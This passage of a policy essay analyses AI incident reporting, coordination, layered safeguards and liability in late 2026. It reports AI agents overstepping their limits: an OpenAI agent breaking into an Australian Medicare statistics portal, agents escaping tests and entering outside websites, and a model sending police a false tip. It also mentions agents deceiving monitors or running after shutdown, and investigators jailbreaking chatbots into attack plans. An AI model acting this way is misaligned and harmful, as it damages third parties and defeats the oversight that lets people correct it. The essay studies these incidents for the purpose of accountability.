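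SB 53 sets a high bar for what counts as an incident. The visa applications hurt nobody and show no sign of raising catastrophic risk, so they probably would not count. Ziosi and the rest of the Carnegie team say California still has to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

A law can also miss incidents that happen before its duties begin. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues for a compulsory national security regime covering AI systems after deployment. Many of the incidents of 2026 happened during training or testing, before such a regime would apply.

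Under both sets of rules in the table, developers must also report to an authority rather than to the victim. The federal practices include notifying victims, but they are voluntary. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that these practices leave victims dangerously exposed.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers the public health insurance program Medicare. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the breach during the review it began after the Hugging Face incident.

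Emails and texts that the government later gave to parliament show what happened next. The dates below are Australian and come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Time since the previous entry |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 (June 18 in the US) | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public files. | |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident. | Up to 54 days |
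| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia uses for security tips from the public. | At least 29 days |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | Staff see the email during a daily check of the inbox. | About 36 hours |
| September 15 | Services Australia confirms the flaw. | 4 days |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach. | 4 days |
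| September 22 | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing. | 3 days |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach. | 2 days |
| October 6 | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appears before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. | 12 days |

A duty to tell the victim within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened the second gap the most. Services Australia would have heard by August 15, about 26 days earlier than it did. The EU code's five-day limit would have expired on August 17, but the report would have gone to Brussels. The 15-day limit in SB 53 would have expired on August 27, but the breach injured nobody and the report would have gone to California.

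A company that wants to establish the facts before alarming a government can still send a short first notice that separates what it knows from what it is checking, and update it later. Meanwhile, anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it for 12 weeks.

No reporting deadline would have closed the first gap, which made up about two-thirds of the time between the breach and the email. A deadline that starts at discovery has no effect until someone discovers the incident, so a company can even benefit from not looking. Legislators could fix this by also requiring companies to monitor their agents, for example by reviewing the logs of every internet-connected agent within a week. Australia's own defenses missed the breach too, and KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that an inquiry will examine why.

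The government was mostly responsible for the nine days it took for word of OpenAI's email to reach the prime minister's office. Services Australia needed an inbox that someone watched around the clock and a rule for when to alert national officials. OpenAI could have helped by telephoning. Its email described a break-in that had already happened as a "security vulnerability," which made it sound like a routine bug report. A standard form that began with "Our model entered your system" could make clear that a break-in had occurred.

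The harm was small. The agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. By the time of the hearing, 109 days after the breach, OpenAI was admitting that its first responses "fell short," according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Kwon said the company had introduced measures to prevent a repeat, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

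Anthropic, like OpenAI, was slow to detect an incident. In July, one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, Anthropic did not detect this until late September and told the police in early October. A 72-hour reporting rule would have sped up that notice by a few days at most.

### What coordination needs, and what the Super Intelligence Force has

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, to coordinate federal AI policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force adopted its charter on October 15, which gives it until mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI.

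Coordination starts with one lead agency, so that a developer knows whom to call. CISA's *NCIRP Update Public Comment Draft* (2025), a draft national plan for cyber incidents, divides the response into four jobs: helping to protect systems, pursuing the attacker, supplying intelligence and running the victim's own response. In an AI control incident, someone must also make sure the developer has stopped its AI agents.

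The Force has made Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, responsible for designing a reporting system for AI companies. For now, under the federal practices, cyber incident reports go to CISA, and voluntary reports on control incidents go to both NIST and the NSA. Michael's system could replace these channels or add another. The Justice Department has also set up its own task force, which will be its main contact with Clayton's task force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

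The lead agency also needs legal authority to demand a report and set a deadline. The Force's leaders have warned companies that delayed notification "will not be tolerated," but they did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting. Clayton said in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) that mandatory reporting was under consideration. For now, a company that delays a report risks legal trouble under general laws but has no fixed deadline.

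Some warnings will rely on classified intelligence, so developers, hospitals and utilities need people with security clearances whom officials can reach quickly. The Force has not announced a list of such contacts or a plan to create one. Without such a list, the NSA might know that a foreign government is exploiting a flaw but have nobody at the affected utility it can legally tell.

Companies also need a way to report incidents that protects the reports from eavesdroppers and from use as evidence. On November 12, the Force discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Developers have a harder problem because one of the Force's vice chairs, Andrew Ferguson, also runs the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several of them.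 Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) adds that the Force will consider how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. A careful lawyer would tell a developer to give the Force as little as possible. The Force could reduce this conflict by having an agency without enforcement powers receive the reports.

Companies that coordinate on incidents could also break competition law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets them exchange technical information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law, but it was due to expire in December 2026. Even if Congress renews it, the law may not cover an incident like the visa applications, which involved no attack, and it would not cover an agreement among rivals to delay their models.

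If OpenAI tells Anthropic that agents can escape through a certain package server, each company can still decide what to do. But if the two agree on when to resume training, they limit competition, and a court may have to decide whether safety justifies the agreement. Congress could pass a narrow antitrust exemption that covers incident facts and safeguards but not prices, customers or release dates. Companies have reason to want written limits because plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination, but the Force has not proposed any.

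Finally, companies and governments need to rehearse their response. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After Action Report* (2024), on a national cyber exercise, found that established relationships were key to coordination even in a highly automated field. A useful AI exercise would start with a weekend call from a developer to a hospital and measure how long the hospital takes to disconnect the right server. NIST may hold smaller discussion-based exercises, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, and the federal practices recommend drills within companies. The Force has not announced an exercise.

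### Channels that already exist

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has an agreement for sharing safety information. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists three subjects the agreement covers: flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, unauthorized access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The institute found it unclear how the agreement is used in detail. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their cases by comparing information directly, so that incident is not evidence that the agreement works.

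Banking, health care and other sectors have information-sharing and analysis centers, many created in the years after a 1998 presidential directive. When a member reports an attack, analysts remove identifying details and warn the other members. After the Cyber Storm IX exercise, participants said they valued sharing networks for their speed and familiarity but thought they could be more useful. This feedback doesn't measure how many attacks the networks prevented. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan proposed a center of this kind for AI.

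### The aviation comparison

Advocates of shared safety data often point to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which brought together American regulators, airlines, manufacturers and unions in the late 1990s. Its analysts studied past accidents, estimated how much risk each possible fix would remove, and chose the best ones for members to adopt.

Starting in 2007, a related program pooled flight-recorder data and voluntary crew reports from many airlines. The nonprofit MITRE held the data and removed identifying details so that an airline could contribute without giving evidence to its regulator or competitors.

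The team is credited with helping to cut the fatality risk in US commercial aviation by 83% between 1998 and 2008, slightly better than its 80% goal. It is uncertain how much of the decline the team caused. Fatal crashes are so rare that one or two can change the figures dramatically, and two crashes in 1996 killed 340 people. Airlines were also buying safer aircraft, and the government separately required cockpit terrain-warning systems, which the team had also promoted. There was no comparable group of airlines without the program. The pooling of flight data began only in 2007, so it can't explain most of the decline.

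Incident data also prevents harm only if someone acts on it. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then found records of 15,214 close approaches between airliners and helicopters near the airport in just over three years before the collision, 85 of them extremely close. A database of AI near-misses would need an official who is required to review it for patterns and is held accountable for ignoring them.

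### Too few reports, or too many

Companies have reasons to keep quiet about incidents. Hoefer points out that a candid report on what engineers knew can help prevent the next incident but can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. CNA reports that AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

Since 1976, pilots have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. A similar system for AI could protect prompt reports of near-misses from use in court while leaving the underlying logs available to victims. It should also impose heavier penalties for hiding incidents, since protection alone gives a company little reason to report something nobody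 else would find.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting. Companies would have to report serious incidents and could report near-misses confidentially, while users and victims could report incidents that a company had missed or concealed.

Easier reporting could produce more reports than the recipients can review. OpenAI's review covered billions of training and test runs. If one run in a million produced a near-miss, every billion runs would generate 1,000 reports, which would take one analyst about six months to read at an hour each. The government could require immediate reports only when an agent affects an outside system, deceives a monitor or keeps running after a shutdown order. For other incidents, a company could send a monthly count of each type with one detailed example.

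The categories would need regular review. The message board that an OpenAI team saw in May 2026 had not yet harmed anyone outside the company, so a simple severity score might have put it in the monthly count. An analyst who noticed the same behavior in several training runs would have had a reason to call OpenAI before July.

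## How to find gaps and assign responsibility across the layers

A set of safeguards can include chip checks, audits, filters and a reporting office and still do nothing about one way of causing harm. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that such gaps are likely when each company reduces hazards only in the part it builds. The essay compares this with the response to Hurricane Katrina, which focused on the broken levee and included a new flood control system costing $14.5 billion, although weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. The essay recommends starting from the harm and mapping every part of the system, human and technical, that helps produce it.

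Anyone judging an AI arrangement can do this in five steps:

1. List the ways harm could come about. Write each one as a chain of events that ends with a victim.
2. Mark the layers that bear on each chain. A layer counts only if someone could use it to prevent, detect or limit the harm in time.
3. Strike out layers that share a cause of failure. If one manager, one data source or one piece of software could defeat two layers, count them as one.
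4. Name an owner for every remaining layer. The owner needs the information, money and authority to act.
5. Test the arrangement by exercise. Stage the event, then record who notices, how long they take and whether they stop it.

### Four cases

This table applies the steps to four ways a hospital could come under attack:

| | An agent acts outside its limits inside a developer | Misuse of a hosted model | Misuse of an open-weight model | A secret training run on smuggled chips |
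|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | An agent escapes from a test and enters the hospital's network | A criminal gets a public chatbot to help with an attack | A criminal downloads a model, removes its refusals and runs it himself | A foreign developer trains a model to carry out attacks |
| Layers that bear on it | Sandbox, monitors, internal audit, embedded evaluators, the hospital's defenses | Pre-release review, refusals, filters, account checks, the hospital's defenses | Review before publication, the hospital's defenses | Buyer checks, resale register, location checks, intelligence, the hospital's defenses |
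| Layers that do not help | Pre-release review, which comes too late; hosting providers' filters | Chip controls; reports on very large rentals | The developer's monitoring; the model's refusals | Audits and pre-release review, since the developer takes no part |
| Layers to count as one | Sandbox and network monitor, if an agent can get around both through the same software | Filters on requests and answers, if the same model runs both | Government and private reviews, if both rely on the developer's tests | Buyer checks and register, if both rely on what buyers declare |
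| Main owner | The manager running the test, who can stop it at any hour | The hosting provider | The hospital, with government help | The agency that licenses chip exports, with intelligence agencies |
| Exercise | Stage an escape on a weekend | Pose as criminals using new accounts | Attack a copy of the hospital's network with an altered model | Move some registered chips without warning |

The first column lists five layers, but most of them belong to one company. An internal audit team can be partly independent if it reports directly to the board, as *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes. Such a team could have checked whether OpenAI's monitors were running before the July tests. Of the layers in that column, only the hospital's defenses are outside the developer's control and don't require access to its offices. Outside defenses can miss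 an agent too. Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission in mid-2026 without the company noticing.

If a model's weights are open, a review can help only before they are published. Afterwards the developer has no logs to monitor and no account to close, so only the hospital's defenses remain. For a biological attack, DNA order screening would be the other main layer.

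More layers nominally cover the secret training run. But once the chips are offline in an unknown building, the only layers left are intelligence gathering, which could reveal the run, and the target's defenses, which could limit the damage.

*Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes one form of the exercise for hosted models, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, has already run. Its investigators posed as attackers and got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce workable plans for bombing a target and disrupting the power grid, each in under 12 hours. A criminal whom one company refuses can evidently try another, so the four companies' safeguards don't count as four layers. A fuller exercise would also record whether the companies noticed the accounts and closed them.

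### When everyone is responsible

When work is spread across several parties, each can blame another. Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap* (2026) describes a typical dispute. The model company says the product company set the model up badly, the product company blames the customer who deployed it, and the customer blames the team that installed it. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* applies the adage "when everyone is in charge, no one is" to the many United Nations bodies that deal with AI.

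The problem also affects how much companies spend to prevent harm. Suppose a precaution costs $3 million and would prevent $10 million in expected harm, and five companies would share the loss equally. A company that paid for the precaution alone would spend $3 million to save itself $2 million. Each would therefore rather wait for another to pay, although the precaution would leave the five companies $7 million better off in total.

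Naming owners in advance reduces this problem. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) proposes four questions for AI agents: what each party may do, who has the power to stop an agent, who can show afterwards what it did, and who bears the cost. For an agent that works on a hospital's records, the hospital decides what the agent may open. The hosting provider keeps the logs and can stop the agent. The contract should settle who pays. A backup contact should be able to act if the main one doesn't answer.

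Saying that the agent acted on its own doesn't answer any of the four questions. As AIhub points out, when an agent deletes a working system, one person defined its permissions, another designed its training, and a third approved its use. An arrangement should record who made those decisions. It also needs one public office answerable for the gaps between companies, because no company has a reason to look for them.

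### What liability does to the incentive to take care

Liability makes a company pay for harm it causes others, which gives it a reason to prevent that harm.

**Negligence.** A company is negligent if it causes harm by failing to take reasonable care. One common test compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. In the earlier hypothetical case, a $100 million delay would avoid $500 million in expected harm, so skipping it would be negligent. A company that expected to pay for all the harm would delay. But if victims could trace only one harm in ten back to the company, its expected payment would fall to $50 million and releasing early would again be cheaper. Negligence law therefore works much better when developers and hosts have to keep logs that help victims trace harm.

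The SC Media column *Humans are the real AI risk* favors a negligence standard over requiring perfection, since nobody can make a model that resists every jailbreak. Sellers would be liable for foreseeable failures they chose not to address. Businesses that gave an agent unrestricted access to their databases, which could include the hospital, would also be liable.

Under **product liability**, the victim generally has to prove that a product was defective, but sometimes doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. This gives the maker a reason to look for flaws that outsiders would struggle to find. US courts have historically treated software as a service rather than a product, but SC Media notes that some have begun to let product liability claims against AI companies proceed. The European Union's revised product liability directive explicitly covers software, including AI. These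 rules fit a chatbot on sale better than an agent that escapes during an internal test, because the developer has not sold the agent.

**Joint liability.** Suppose a hospital loses $20 million, and a court assigns 50% of the blame to the developer, 30% to the host and 20% to an app maker that has gone bankrupt. If each pays only its own share, the hospital can't recover the app maker's $4 million. Under joint liability, it can collect the full $20 million from the developer, which can then try to recover the host's share. Large companies therefore have a reason to check their partners' safeguards, but they may also refuse to work with small firms. Many states limit joint liability for parties that were only slightly at fault.

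**Insurance.** A company with $2 billion in assets can't fully pay for a $50 billion harm. If the chance of that harm is 1%, the company's expected loss is $20 million, while society's is $500 million. Requiring the company to carry $10 billion in coverage would raise the expected payout to $100 million, which its premiums would have to cover. An insurer could charge less to developers with better monitoring. If it charged everyone the same, insurance would weaken the incentive to take care. Insurers also have little claims history on which to base prices, and one flaw in a popular model could lead to thousands of claims at once.

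Protecting developers from lawsuits after they pass an audit gives them a strong reason to pass but little reason to do more. If the standard is weak or the auditor lenient, victims lose their claims and the developer loses its main incentive to fix what the auditor missed. California's SB 813 is safer because courts can consider an audit without treating it as conclusive. A stronger version could presume that a developer who passed had taken reasonable care, unless the developer hid a known risk.

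Liability is weakest in the last two columns of the table. A criminal with an open-weight model may be impossible to find or too poor to pay, and an American court has little power over a secret foreign developer. Suing the company that published the weights might make it more careful in the future, but it would not recover the copies. Cockburn (2026) argues that liability alone cannot close the accountability gap in high-stakes settings such as health care, and that efforts to harmonize liability rules in Europe have not produced a settled solution.

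### US law and inquiries in late 2026

As of December 4, Congress had not passed a law on who pays when a frontier model causes harm. Victims must rely on general law, mostly state law. Fines under the new state AI laws punish developers but don't compensate victims. Sheppard's *AI Governance In 2027* (2026) reminds companies that existing rules on misleading claims, personal data and contracts still apply to AI, and that a federal proposal changes nothing until it becomes law.

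Two proposals would go further. A bill from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, would make developers liable for reasonably foreseeable injuries, with heavier penalties for willful violations. A proposal from Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, would make companies liable for the results if they knowingly hide serious risks. Kornbluh also suggests letting courts treat a broken safety rule as evidence of negligence, and letting citizens sue to enforce the rules, as environmental laws do.

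The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry concerns unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers. Baker Botts expects the agency to demand documents and testimony from executives. The inquiry could make a voluntary promise enforceable if a developer has advertised a safeguard it doesn't use, but it could also encourage companies to promise less. The Super Intelligence Force is separately considering how existing liability laws apply. On December 3, Nvidia's Jensen Huang appeared a second time before congressional committees to answer questions about the Megaspeed affair, according to The Contrarian's *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*.

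### Concentration of power and surveillance

Critics can also object that sharing information across the layers would threaten privacy, because the gaps in monitoring that help attackers also protect everyone else. If a security agency could combine chip registers, cloud records and hosting providers' logs, it could track a journalist's questions or a company's unreleased research.

The president already has considerable power over the federal layers. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) note in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the government lifted its June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI through informal negotiations. They cite two legal scholars who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. Creating an independent agency may not help much, because the Supreme Court now lets the president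 fire the heads of most such agencies at will, as Kornbluh explains.

The White House could therefore be a common cause of failure. A president who wanted to help a favored company could weaken Commerce's chip licenses, the NSA's model reviews and the Force's incident reports at the same time. State enforcement, courts and foreign regulators fail for different reasons, so a broad federal override of state laws would remove some of the independent layers.

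Handing the work to industry would concentrate power in companies. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a self-regulatory body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American securities brokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress under a government regulator's supervision. Venturini and Meira (2026), in *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure*, cite a UN scientific panel's concern that concentrated AI capacity could let companies capture their regulators.

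Four limits would reduce the danger:

- Narrow purpose. The law should list the harms it covers and bar other uses of the data, such as in tax or immigration cases. Chip, cloud and user records should stay in separate databases, and officials should combine them only for a named suspect.
- Published criteria. Companies should be able to predict what will trigger a check. Publishing decisions also creates precedents that outsiders can criticize, as Yoshino and Lemos argue.
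- Judicial review. Officials should need a warrant to read a user's requests, and a company should be able to challenge an order quickly. In an emergency, the judge's review could follow within days.
- Expiry dates. Intrusive powers should end unless Congress renews them after seeing how officials used them. Basic duties, such as telling a victim about a break-in, should be permanent.

Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* calls for an additional layer that acts in the public interest and belongs to neither companies nor governments. This layer could check whether officials respect the limits set for them, but only if it had a legal right to see the records.

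### Testing published plans

Karoum (2026), in *AI Needs an Accountability Architecture*, offers a seven-step plan for governing frontier AI, on the grounds that the technology is outpacing the institutions meant to govern it. The number of steps in such a plan matters less than which harms they cover, who carries them out and whether they could fail together. The proposals that Kornbluh collected in November, treated as a single plan, show how this test works:

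| Proposal | Where it could help | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A working off switch for the most powerful models | An escaped agent or a hosted model | Downloaded copies; anything nobody notices |
| Government-assigned testers who check models before release or broad internal use | A hosted model, or an open-weight model before publication | Escapes during training; secret developers |
| Customer identity checks | A hosted model | Users who run a model themselves |
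| Compulsory incident reports | Other organizations an escaped agent might attack | Incidents that the developer hasn't detected |
| Liability for foreseeable injuries | An escaped agent or a hosted model | Attackers whom victims can't find or sue |

These proposals cover developers well, but none directly helps a hospital defend itself. Once a criminal has downloaded an open-weight model, the hospital's own defenses are the only layer left. Former Treasury Secretary Hank Paulson, in *النظام المالي الأمريكي لا يواكب الذكاء الاصطناعي*, would fill that gap with shared cybersecurity tools, technical help and emergency support for hospitals, smaller banks and utilities. He also wants to expand the Super Intelligence Force, with central roles for the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and national security agencies, so his plan would need the limits on power more than most plans would.

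Americans for Responsible Innovation assigns responsibility more clearly, to the government, which would test each covered developer's models and inspect its safety practices from the outset. Accredited private verifiers could help later, but only the government could impose binding consequences. If the government office in charge lacked staff or gave in to political pressure, no verifier could act in its place. An expert report commissioned by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposes letting the state order a dangerous model shut down, which would reduce this weakness.

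### Cost and what to strengthen first

The easiest gaps to close are those where a layer exists but nobody uses it. OpenAI already had better monitors in July, and Services Australia already had an inbox for security reports. Closing these gaps mostly requires staff time and a clear owner.

Closing other gaps will take new money. Kornbluh contrasts the roughly $10 million a year that the US spends on its AI testing center with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends overseeing drugs. The center's $10 million would not pay for many of the tasks now proposed for government testers, though the comparison doesn't show what its budget should be, since the FDA oversees thousands of products.

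A planner can compare options by estimating how much harm each would prevent per dollar, after allowing for shared causes of failure. Suppose each of the four cases causes $50 million in expected harm a year. Another filter for hosted models costs $2 million, but because it resembles the existing filters, it prevents only 5% of the harm in one case, or $2.5 million. Better backups and faster patching at hospitals cost $10 million and prevent 10% of the harm in all four cases, or $20 million. The hospital program costs five times as much but prevents $2 of harm per dollar, compared with $1.25 for the filter.

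Percy and Garcez argue in *LLM Accountability* that if the worst risks arise in infrastructure that many companies share, supplier licensing and incident reporting should play a larger role than audits of the businesses that use a model.

The ranking depends on uncertain estimates. If the hospital program prevented only 5% of the harm, it would save $10 million, the same as its cost, and the filter would be the better choice. A trial at a few hospitals, with staged attacks before and after the improvements, would show which estimate was closer before anyone paid for the whole program.
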